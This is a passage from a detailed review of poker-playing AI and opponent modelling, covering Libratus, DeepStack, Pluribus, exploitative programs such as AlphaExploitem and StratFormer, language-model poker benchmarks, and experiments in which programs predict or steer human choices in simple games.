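After 120,000 hands, Libratus was ahead by $1,766,250 in play money, or 14.7 chips (147 mbb) a hand, and it had beaten each of the four professionals individually. Brown and Sandholm report a statistical significance of 99.98 percent (p = 0.0002), mainly to give a sense of how much luck the game involves. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play during the match, but Brown and Sandholm consider a margin this large over so many hands unambiguous anyway.

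*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* reports that the players lost ground to Libratus for three days, recovered, and were only $50,000 behind by the end of the sixth day. Every evening they studied records of the day's hands, which the university gave them. On the sixth night they decided to re-raise with every hand they received, using a bet size that they had reason to think Libratus handled badly. The plan failed, which they blamed partly on bad luck, and they never got close again.

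The program did not adapt to the players' individual styles or play differently against each of them, though some came to suspect that it did. McAulay said it was hard to tell without the statistics software he normally used online: "Is it folding less? We were never sure." Les correctly noticed that the program kept improving, as it was repairing its strategy every night. It is hard to say how much the repairs contributed, because the players' attack, luck and tiredness all changed over the same days.

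Tiredness may have hurt the professionals' play a good deal. According to Financial Advisor, each had to finish 1,500 hands a day and often played past 10 pm. Michael Bowling, who led the rival group behind DeepStack, questioned whether people play at their best after weeks of this. Near the end, Kim said he had played very badly the day before and made many big mistakes out of frustration. The 147 mbb therefore measures Libratus against these four people under these conditions, and fresher opponents might have lost less.

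### DeepStack

DeepStack, from Bowling's group at the University of Alberta and colleagues in Prague, played its matches in November and December 2016, a few weeks before Libratus. It also approximated an equilibrium in two-player no-limit hold'em, but it worked out a new strategy from the current situation at each decision instead of using a blueprint. It used each strategy for one action and then discarded it.

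DeepStack usually looked ahead only to the end of the betting round, because solving to the end of the hand every time would have taken far too long. It used a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth from there. The researchers had trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations that they had solved beforehand, and used no human games.

Between decisions, DeepStack needed to store only the probability that it held each possible hand, given its own play so far, and an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. The method does not need to infer the opponent's cards from their bets, although *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* explains that the program used such an estimate at the start of a round to speed up the calculation. DeepStack's strategy was also static, meaning that in the same situation it would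 choose among its actions with the same probabilities against any opponent.

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries to play against DeepStack. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did. The three best players received prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

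Three thousand hands would normally be too few to tell much about one person. The researchers got more information from them with a technique called AIVAT. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. The technique starts from what the program actually won and corrects for good and bad luck. If the program received a strong hand, AIVAT subtracts about what that hand is worth above the average. It does the same for the program's own random choices, such as a bluff that happened to come at a good moment. Each correction averages out to zero, even if the estimates behind it are poor, so the method favours neither side and nobody can improve their score by adapting their play to it.

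In the DeepStack match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by 85 percent. The number of hands needed for a given certainty is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the researchers needed only about 1/44 as many. Corrected for luck, DeepStack's win rate was 486 mbb, with a 95 percent margin of error of 40. The top-ranked player finished 515 mbb ahead of DeepStack before the correction and 70 mbb behind after it, with a margin of error of 119 on the corrected figure. DeepStack's wins over the other ten players who finished were all statistically significant.

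DeepStack's professional opponents were weaker than the ones Libratus faced. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game, and Bowling conceded the point to Financial Advisor. The luck-corrected losses of the 11 who finished ranged from 70 to about 1,000 mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of the small and big blinds, so two of the 11 would have lost less by folding everything. DeepStack used the same strategy against them as against everyone else. Near-equilibrium play can therefore be very profitable against people who make expensive mistakes, and the difference between DeepStack's 486 mbb and Libratus's 147 is probably due more to the opponents than to the programs.

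Moravčík and colleagues also tested how exploitable DeepStack was. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game this size, so they used a program that has access to its opponent's strategy and searches for profitable replies under simplifying assumptions. Against three leading programs from the annual computer poker competition, it won more than 3,000 mbb. Against DeepStack, it lost at least 350 mbb in every version they tried. This kind of test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a more sophisticated search might still find a weakness.

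### Pluribus

The minimax guarantee does not extend to six-player poker, but Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus with much the same methods. It began with a blueprint from self-play among six copies of the program. Brown and Sandholm report that this took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. The blueprint used 12,400 core-hours, compared with about 6 million for Libratus's blueprint.

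During play, Pluribus followed the blueprint in most of the first betting round and then searched for a better strategy. With six players, searching to the end of the hand every time, as Libratus had done, would have taken too much computation. But stopping early causes a problem in games with hidden information. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses first, in secret. It looks one move ahead and assumes that the other player will then pick at random, as in equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors all seem to be worth zero, so the program has no reason not to choose rock every time, and a real opponent would soon start playing paper.

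Pluribus avoided this by letting every player still in the hand, including itself, choose among four ways of continuing past the point where the search stopped. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) explains that each version was made by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five and then rescaling. For example, if the blueprint folds 20 percent of the time, calls 50 percent and raises 30 percent, the version that leans towards folding folds about 56 percent of the time. A lopsided plan does badly in this search because some opponent can switch to a continuation that exploits it. All four continuations came from the blueprint, and the human players' actions did not change them.

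Pluribus estimated which cards the others held by assuming that they had been acting as it would have acted in their place, so in a sense it used itself as its opponent model. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search unsafe because it can produce highly exploitable strategies, even with two players. They chose it because careful versions usually win more in practice than safe search, and because it was about four times faster in six-player poker. To limit the risk, they had Pluribus solve again from the start of each betting round, allowing for opponents who had played that round differently than it assumed.

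Pluribus played professionals in two formats. In one, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played against Pluribus for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each professional had won at least $1 million at poker. They kept the same aliases throughout, so they could track each other's habits, and they knew which player was the program. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on results. In the other format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands at home against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude, because they did not adapt their play and had no information about who was in the other seats.

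The win rates below are corrected for luck with a version of AIVAT. The p-values are one-tailed, so they test only whether Pluribus was better than the humans. After the paper was finished, Facebook AI added the result for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this form of poker.

| Humans | Hands | Pluribus's advantage (mbb) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at a time, against one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
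| Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Elias and Ferguson together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not given |

These results are less certain than those of the two-player matches. In the five-human format, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb, so it just includes zero. The two formats agree, which strengthens the evidence, but Loeliger's result is close to a tie, so the matches don't establish that Pluribus beats every human by a wide margin. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* quotes Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who took no part in the work, as saying it had not been clear that the two-player techniques would be enough against the best professionals at a larger table. Pluribus answers that question for six-player poker,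 but no theorem yet establishes how well it would do against other people or in other games.

In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported that they had used self-play and search to far surpass top humans at Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces. Their program cost a few thousand dollars to train. Earlier programs had cost millions and still fell short of the best humans.

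### Where the winnings came from

The published win rates are totals, so they cannot be used to identify which decisions lost the professionals money. According to theory, the losing decisions in the two-player matches were limited to actions that no equilibrium would use with the same hand, such as calling a large bet when folding is clearly better.

This casts some doubt on the explanation Elias gave after playing Pluribus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) quotes him as saying that its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which people try to do but mostly can't do consistently. Good mixing would explain why professionals found it hard to win money from Pluribus. It explains less well why they lost money to it, because equilibrium play doesn't profit from opponents' poor mixing, at least with two players.

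Unfamiliar bets are a more likely source of losses. Sandholm said Libratus would bet as little as a tenth of the pot or as much as 20 times the pot, sizes that poker books treat as mistakes. It also shifted all its bet sizes by up to 8 percent from one hand to the next, so the players had to keep adjusting. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 who played against Pluribus, said several of its plays were ones "humans simply are not making at all", especially in the sizes of its bets. Pluribus also made far more "donk bets" (opening a betting round with a bet after only calling in the round before) than professionals do. Professionals have a good idea of how to respond to a situation they have met thousands of times, but they have to work out how to respond to an unusual situation at the table, where errors are more likely.

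The humans probably also lost a lot in the last two betting rounds. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Sandholm says that Libratus analysed the cards perfectly at that stage. The professionals responded with more aggressive moves early in the hand, which he thought were attempts to avoid the later rounds. Similarly, Ferguson told Facebook AI that Pluribus was very good at "thin value bets", which are bets with a hand only slightly more likely than not to win if called. Ferguson tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations, which Brown and Sandholm give as one possible reason he lost less than Elias, along with skill and luck.

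None of the professionals found a weakness they could keep profiting from, whereas people have found such weaknesses in other programs. Brown and Sandholm note that top players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 lost to AI systems at first but learned to beat them with experience. They suggest this happened because the methods behind those systems were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

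Libratus faced a more demanding test of this kind than Pluribus did. Its four opponents each played 30,000 hands against it and studied the records together every evening, although it also repaired itself overnight. Pluribus did not repair itself, but the busiest of its 13 opponents played only 9,121 hands. The researchers also asked all 13 not to discuss the experiment with anyone during it. A group pooling its observations for several weeks might have found more.

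### The designers' case against exploitation

Brown and Sandholm's first reason for leaving exploitation out is that a program that exploits its opponents risks being exploited in return. Sandholm gave the same reason to Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*. The risk was real in the 2017 match, because the professionals were searching the hand records for exploitable habits and had shown against Claudico that they could profit from them.

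Their second reason, given in the Pluribus paper, is that outside small games, existing methods of exploitation must learn from too many hands of an opponent's play to compete with human ability. In the Pluribus results, for example, one professional's win rate after 9,121 hands was 142 mbb, with a standard error of 86, even after a modest correction for luck. That is too imprecise to say with confidence that this person was a winning player against those opponents.

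Some habits can be measured in far fewer hands than a win rate. If a player has faced the same kind of bet 100 times, the standard error on how often she folds to it is at most 5 percentage points, which would be enough to spot someone who folds far too often. But most situations late in a hand, when the pots are largest, come up rarely, so a program would have to guess at a player's habits there from her play elsewhere. The argument that there was too little data is also weaker for the Libratus match, where each professional played 30,000 hands, than for Pluribus, which played only 10,000 hands in all against 13 opponents.

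Both reasons concern what was practical with the methods of the time, and neither shows that a good opponent model would have won less than equilibrium play did. No exploitative program played the same professionals, so there is no result to compare with Libratus's 147 mbb or Pluribus's 48. Researchers could search the complete public records of the DeepStack matches for habits worth exploiting, but the records could not show how the players would have reacted once someone began exploiting those habits.

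The win rates are a poor guide to how much more the programs could have won. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* gives an example from two competition programs, Slumbot and Act1. They finished within 20 mbb of each other head to head, but the researchers measured Act1 as 1,300 mbb less exploitable. Similarly, a professional who lost only a little to Libratus or DeepStack may have played close to equilibrium, or may have had large weaknesses that neither program was built to look for.

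## Experiments between programs: exploiting weak poker players

When both players are programs, researchers can calculate how much equilibrium play and a best response would each win against the same opponent. They can therefore measure how much an opponent model adds, which they could not do in the matches against professionals. In the clearest recent experiment, a program that adapted to weak opponents won more than twice as much as equilibrium play did, but the game had only six cards and the opponents followed fixed scripts.

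### Early opponent models

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, first held in 2006, ranked its entrants in two ways. One ranking added up what each program won from all the others, which rewarded taking large sums from weak entrants. The other repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total and recalculated the remaining totals without it. Money won from weak entrants soon stopped counting, so this ranking favoured programs that rarely lost to anyone.

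*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) describes a method, first presented in 2005, for modelling an opponent. The program starts with 1,000 strategies that the opponent might be using. After each hand, it multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability that a player using it would have acted as the opponent did. If a fold leaves the opponent's cards hidden, the calculation allows for every hand the opponent could have held.

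Suppose the bettor in the earlier example thinks his opponent is equally likely to be someone who calls 70 percent of the time or someone who calls 50 percent of the time. Each call multiplies the odds in favour of 70 percent by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each fold multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The odds are only 2.3 to 1 after seven calls in the first 10 bets, but reach 27 to 1 after 28 calls in the first 40.

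Southey and colleagues invented Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, as a small test for such methods. In 200-hand matches, their program put nearly all the weight on one candidate within 20 hands, and it won more than an equilibrium strategy did. But they drew the opponents from the same distribution as the candidates, which they acknowledge is the best possible case for the program.

Texas hold'em was harder, even in the version with fixed bet sizes. A player almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so the program has to use an opponent's play in one situation to predict their play in others. An expert described possible opponents with a few general traits, such as how often they bluff compared with equilibrium play. After 200 hands, the program was only slightly ahead of an older one that relied on observed frequencies. Southey and colleagues suggest 200 hands may have been too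 few.

After a few unlucky hands of Leduc hold'em, the older program could wrongly infer that its opponent always had a winning hand and start folding. Folding then kept it from seeing the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

### AlphaExploitem

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to adapt to opponents without telling it which habits to look for. They started from AlphaHoldem, an earlier program that learned strong poker by playing against past versions of itself. AlphaHoldem processes the cards and the current hand's betting separately, then combines them to choose an action. It ignores all previous hands.

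AlphaExploitem adds a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers learn which parts of a long sequence matter for the next decision. This one condenses each completed hand into a list of numbers, then combines those lists into a description of the session so far. The program uses that description alongside the current cards and bets.

In training, the program played a league of its strongest past versions, a wider selection of past versions, and a set of weak players that the researchers had written by hand. There were seven weak players for Kuhn poker and eight for Leduc hold'em. The table shows what equilibrium play and a best response win from the eight Leduc players, in big blinds per hand. (The paper uses chips and big blinds interchangeably.)

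| Weak player | How it plays | Equilibrium play wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | chooses any legal action | 0.66 | 2.38 |
| Maniac | raises 95 percent of the time | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| Aggressive fish | raises early, then usually folds without a pair | 0.22 | 1.95 |
| Loose-aggressive | plays most hands and raises often | 0.54 | 1.83 |
| Calling station | never raises or folds | 0.64 | 1.47 |
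| Folder | folds at almost every chance | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Nit | folds weak cards and raises strong ones | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Rock | plays cautiously and seldom raises | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The researchers reserved other weak players for testing, seven in Kuhn poker and twelve in Leduc hold'em. They also tested the trained program with all previous hands hidden from it. The next table shows average winnings per hand. Its last column averages the paper's best-response figures for the individual players.

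| Opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, past hands hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won 2.7 times as much as equilibrium play did from the players it had trained against, and 2.2 times as much from new players. It gained 0.69 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play against the first group, which is 62 percent of what perfect prediction would have added, and 0.63 against the second, which is 45 percent. When it could not see past hands, it won about as much from the new players as equilibrium play did, so its advantage over them came from observing how they played.

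The program gained most against the players who raised or bluffed too much, and could win little from the nit and the rock. Murgoci and colleagues report that it nearly broke even against an equilibrium player in Leduc.

The Kuhn version of the maniac always bets with the Jack and the King and always calls with the Queen. Equilibrium players sometimes make these plays too, and the maniac's only error is making them too often, so equilibrium play wins nothing from it on average. A best response wins a quarter of the opening stake per hand.

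### StratFormer

Opponents as crude as the maniac are easy to recognise. In Leduc hold'em, Caen and colleagues used a harder set, the twelve flawed players whose errors equilibrium play barely exploited. These are six types of player, each in a mild and a strong version.

StratFormer, which Caen and colleagues built to exploit them, is also a transformer. Its input has one entry for each decision by either player. Each entry contains the visible cards, the pot, the latest actions, and running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation, such as when facing a raise. The network outputs its own next action and a prediction of the opponent's.

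Training began with imitation of an equilibrium strategy, until the program agreed with it on 96 percent of actions. StratFormer then learned to predict 50 other flawed players while still playing the equilibrium strategy. Only after that did it learn to exploit them, by copying a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to each player. The weight on equilibrium play was

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

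where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.20, the weight was 17.5 percent. At 0.40 or above it was zero, and the program learned only from the best response.

The table shows how much more StratFormer won than equilibrium play did with the same cards, in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent's error | Mild version | Strong version |
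|---|---|---|
| Raises far too much | +0.173 | +0.821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | −0.020 | +0.193 |
| Raises too little | −0.058 | +0.139 |
| Plays few hands and mostly calls | +0.071 | +0.046 |
| Folds too much | −0.021 | +0.084 |
| Calls too much | −0.171 | +0.013 |

StratFormer's average gain was 0.106, but about two thirds of it came from the strong version of the player who raises too much. Without that player, the average is 0.041. A best response would have won about 0.46 on average from the twelve opponents, so StratFormer won roughly a quarter of what was available. AlphaExploitem probably did better mainly because its opponents made cruder errors. Competent humans are unlikely to raise 95 percent of the time, so StratFormer's smaller gains are probably the better guide to what such methods could win from them.

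StratFormer did worst against the mild version of the player that calls too much. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too often against an opponent that rarely folds. They conclude that a program must learn how to respond to an opponent as well as how to predict it accurately.

Against an equilibrium player, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play would have, and a version trained from the start to copy only best responses did 0.101 worse. That version's average gain against the weak players was no larger than StratFormer's, so keeping some equilibrium play in the training seems to have reduced profit little, if at all.

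The result against an equilibrium player is weak evidence that the program is safe, though both papers use it that way. Always choosing paper in rock-paper-scissors would pass the same test, even though that strategy is highly exploitable. Researchers would need to test an exploitative program against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses, or one that pretends to have a habit and then changes it, to find out how risky the program is.

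### Claims about full-size poker

*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (Yi and Yi, 2025) measures how often each no-limit hold'em program's favourite action matches a reference strategy. The test situations are randomly generated descriptions consisting of the betting round, the chance of winning and the general type of shared cards. The experiments do not test exploitation, although the paper's title describes the agents as "profit-maximizing". The programs never play a hand against a weak opponent, and the paper reports no winnings.

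That reference is doubtful. In one place the paper describes it as the output of a long run of MCCFR, a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm. In another it is a simple formula that raises more often as the chance of winning rises above 55 percent and folds more often as it falls below 45. With two players, MCCFR matched the reference every time, as expected if MCCFR had produced it. With six players, it matched 2.1 percent of the time, the same as random play, although the text describes it as the best or nearly the best method at every table size. According to the paper's checklist, AI did over 95 percent of the experimental work, analysis and writing. The paper provides no evidence about how much exploitation earns.

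An honours thesis at NYU Shanghai by Li (2026) comes closer. Li's program, CEO-Poker, combines an equilibrium-style strategy with an exploitative one and shifts between them as it learns about the opponent. It did not beat Slumbot, the near-equilibrium program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. But one version won substantially more than Slumbot did from opponents that were clearly far from equilibrium.

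### Language models at the poker table

Large language models have learned much poker advice from their training text, and they can read the record of a match during play. But most tests measure how close their play comes to equilibrium rather than how well they exploit weak players.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), Provost, Ilenic and colleagues had 14 model versions each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium and had beaten Slumbot by 194 mbb over 150,000 hands. The models saw only the current hand. The researchers corrected the results for luck with AIVAT, the method used in the DeepStack match.

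In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) later tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same program. They also gave three models rules written by experienced players. Ordinary code classifies the shared cards, the model's hand and the betting so far, then selects the relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions for the model to choose from. The table gives the results in mbb.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
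|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −132 | −57 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 | |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −392 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | |
| Grok 4 | −600 | |
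| GPT-4o | −649 | |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −1,079 | |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1,897 | |

The uncertainty on most of these scores is between 20 and 150 mbb, so the order of the leading models means little, but the improvement over time is clear. A program that always folded lost 646 mbb, less than GPT-4 lost in the same test.

GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 percent of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Basic errors like this help explain why the rules made such a difference. Li and colleagues also tested the rules without a language model, and always taking the first action on the list lost 132 mbb. GPT-5.5 lost the same amount without the rules, so the model and the rules each did much worse alone than together.

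Like other equilibrium players, GTO Wizard AI does not exploit a model that takes reasonable actions too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues think the models have large weaknesses of this kind. For instance, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. An exploitative program might therefore win much more from these models than GTO Wizard AI did.

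Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, gave a language model direct access to an equilibrium solver. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to query the solver for an action and then explain that action. The resulting system, ToolPoker, lost 3 chips over 100 games of Leduc hold'em against an equilibrium program, compared with 68.5 for the unmodified model.

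Dai and colleagues also conclude that large models can exploit opponents who are not playing an equilibrium. Their main evidence is that some models beat programs trained by reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips over 100 games of Leduc. But the matches are too short to separate skill at exploitation from luck. A player can win or lose up to 14 chips in a single game. If the typical amount is 4, luck alone could easily shift the total over 100 games by 40, though playing each deal from both seats would reduce this.

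*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger tournament between ten language models, with 20,000 hands for each pair. It did instruct the models to exploit their opponents' tendencies, but otherwise to play an equilibrium strategy. The models played in blocks of 100 hands and could read the full record of the block so far, including the cards of players who had folded.

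GPT-5.2 won the most, at 466 mbb, followed by o3 at 297 and Grok 4 at 271. Claude Opus 4.5 won 176, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 128 and Gemini 3 Flash won 55. The other four lost money: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini, which lost 949.

Grok 4 came third even though it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made its money through large wins in favourable match-ups, and it won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Against GTO Wizard AI, it did worse than any other leading model. Although the two tests used different instructions, their results resemble the old competition's two rankings in showing that a player can be good at taking money from weak opponents and still lose heavily to a strong one.

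These totals do not show how much the models adapted, because a model could have won by playing the same way against everyone and making fewer basic errors. It would be more informative to compare the first and last hands of each block, or to hide the earlier hands, as Murgoci and colleagues did with AlphaExploitem. *Poker Arena* (2026) includes a test of this kind with seven leading models. A memory of past play helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude, but the whole study covered only 1,000 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose their models in February 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

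### How many hands a model needs

Researchers need many hands both to measure how much a program wins and to let the program learn about its opponent. Measuring winnings over too few hands can produce absurd results. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), several language models each played 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, won by 2,785 mbb, about 19 times Libratus's margin over the professionals, while GPT-5 won by 120 mbb. Luck corrections and mirrored cards reduce the number of hands needed for measurement, but they do not give the program more information about its opponent.

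Learning about an opponent is easy in Leduc hold'em because the game has only 936 distinct decision situations, so the same ones keep coming up. Learning is much slower in a large game. In the earlier example, it took forty bets to become fairly confident that a caller calls 70 percent of the time rather than 50. If that kind of bet comes up once in 50 hands, seeing forty takes 2,000 hands. But Southey and colleagues assumed that a program might get only two or three hundred hands against a person.

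The program also has to assume that the opponent's habits stay the same while it collects this evidence. Southey and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and it is one reason for caution about the newer results too. The weak players that AlphaExploitem and StratFormer faced never reacted to losing. The closest thing to an exception was a new Kuhn player that switched between two styles every 50 hands, whatever its opponent did. A person who keeps losing to the same play will usually try something else, perhaps before the program has finished learning the original habit.

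A program can learn an opponent's habits faster if it starts with a good model of how people usually play, because it then needs only enough hands to find out how that opponent differs from others. Southey and colleagues proposed building such a model from records of human games.

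## Experiments in which a machine models its human opponents

Programs that predict what people will do have won more from them than equilibrium play would have. In rock-paper-scissors, the gain is about 12 percent of the stake per round. In chess, a program tuned to play against people can start without its queen and still beat most of them. Few of the experiments include the most informative control, which is to have similar people play the same program with its predictions switched off.

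### Predicting the next move

In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play earns zero on average against any opponent, so a program that keeps winning must be predicting its opponents' moves. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built from Markov chains, which are tables of how often each move has followed the player's most recent ones. In the first 20 rounds of one game, the player chose scissors and then paper four times, and followed the pair with scissors three times and rock once. When the player next chooses scissors and then paper, the program favours rock, which beats scissors.

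The program keeps five such tables, for memories of one to five moves. Before each round, it works out which table would have scored best over the last five rounds and uses that one. It can therefore change tables quickly if the player changes style.

Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds for money, knowing that their opponent was an AI. Forty-one faced the five-table program, which won an average of 37 more rounds than it lost. The other 11 faced a version with ten tables, which finished an average of 36 rounds ahead. A player choosing at random would typically finish about 14 rounds ahead or behind in one session, but these differences would nearly cancel out in an average over 41 sessions. The program beat more than 95 percent of the students, and its best result was 198 wins, 55 draws and 47 losses.

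To build a lead of 37, the program needs to predict the next move correctly only about 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, if a wrong prediction is as likely to produce a draw as a loss. The average student earned between 5 and 6 yuan less than the 50 yuan paid for breaking even.

Most of the winning margin came from patterns in the order of moves. The students chose rock slightly too often, about 107 times in 300, but a program that always played paper would have finished only about 10 rounds ahead, even if nobody noticed.

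Switching between tables may not have helped. In the 11 sessions with ten tables, the program finished 36 ahead on average. It would have finished 48 ahead if it had used only the table with a four-move memory. However, the students were responding to the moves they saw, and they might have played differently against a single table. Also, the researchers could identify the best table only after the sessions.

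Other programs that learned from their human opponents gained nothing. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) tested two formulas that economists use to describe how people learn in repeated games. Both formulas make an action more likely if it has paid well. The researchers fitted the formulas to records of people playing each other, then had new participants play against the formulas.

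The formulas detected departures from equilibrium that people missed, and they shifted towards the best response, but the shifts were too small to raise earnings much. The programs did not earn significantly more than people in the same role in any of the six versions of the experiment, and in two versions the people earned significantly more. Shachat and Swarthout attribute this mainly to how the formulas turn scores into probabilities, which kept the programs choosing the worse action too often. The programs had an adequate opponent model but used it poorly, much as StratFormer did against opponents who called too much.

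### What people notice and how they adapt

Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, measured how far a program can depart from equilibrium before people take advantage of it. Their game was a lopsided version of matching pennies. The first player wins 1 token from the second if both choose left, and 2 if both choose right. Otherwise no tokens change hands. In equilibrium, each player chooses left two thirds of the time.

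The 102 students each played 200 rounds against a computer that chose left at a fixed rate, between 19 and 91 percent depending on the student. They knew they would face the same opponent throughout, but not that it was a computer. On average, they moved towards the best response and raised their earnings when the computer's rate was more than about 15 percentage points from equilibrium. A third of them made no clear move towards the best response, and some students in the second role failed to profit even when the computer chose left only 30 percent of the time.

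Small departures from equilibrium are hard to spot, and exploiting them gains little. Against a computer that chose left 75 percent of the time, the first player's best response earned 0.75 tokens a round, compared with 0.67 in equilibrium. Against one that chose left 19 percent of the time, the best response earned 1.62 tokens.

People also have many habits that a program can find. In *How do people play against Nash opponents in games* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008), people unknowingly played against a computer that used its equilibrium strategy, and only a minority played equilibrium themselves.

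People do better against programs that adapt in a simple way. Shachat and Swarthout describe a 1967 experiment by David Messick in which the program played a best response to the average of all its opponent's past moves. People earned substantially more than the value of the game against this program, and more still when it used only the last five rounds. Such a program tends to repeat a move for long stretches, so a person who sees the pattern can easily predict it.

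People also become harder to predict when a program is exploiting them. Spiliopoulos (2008), in *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, had people play 100 rounds against three programs, each designed to exploit a different way of playing. One targeted win-stay/lose-shift, the common habit of repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. People facing that program used the habit much less. People also randomised better, though not perfectly, against programs that could recognise longer patterns.

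It is less clear that careful thought protects people. Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive load and mixed strategies*, asked participants to remember either a one-digit or a six-digit number while they played. Each person played 50 rounds against a program designed to exploit them and 50 against one they could exploit. The exploitative programs played the equilibrium strategy half the time to limit their own risk. There was some evidence that people earned more while remembering the long number. Those with the short number improved more from round to round, but they seem to have lost earnings by experimenting too much early on.

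Machines may learn patterns faster than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. Many of the programs followed a rule, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move, 90 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 found the patterns sooner than people did and won more often overall, although people eventually reached a similar win rate.

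The researchers then searched for short computer programs that predicted each group's choices. The program that best described people counted only how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini counted how often each move followed the one before, the same idea as the one-move table in the Zhejiang program. Neither people nor the language models did well against opponents that also adapted to them. The models did not play people, so the experiment shows a faster way of learning about opponents but not how much a language model could win from a person.

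### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to change what people do as well as predict it. For each task, they trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of ordinary play. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a chosen goal. They used the imitation because training the adversary on real people would have taken too long. Once the adversary could steer the imitation, they tested it on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

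In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent each time their square carried a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry one. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The researchers required it to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it could not reward the target more often than the other square.

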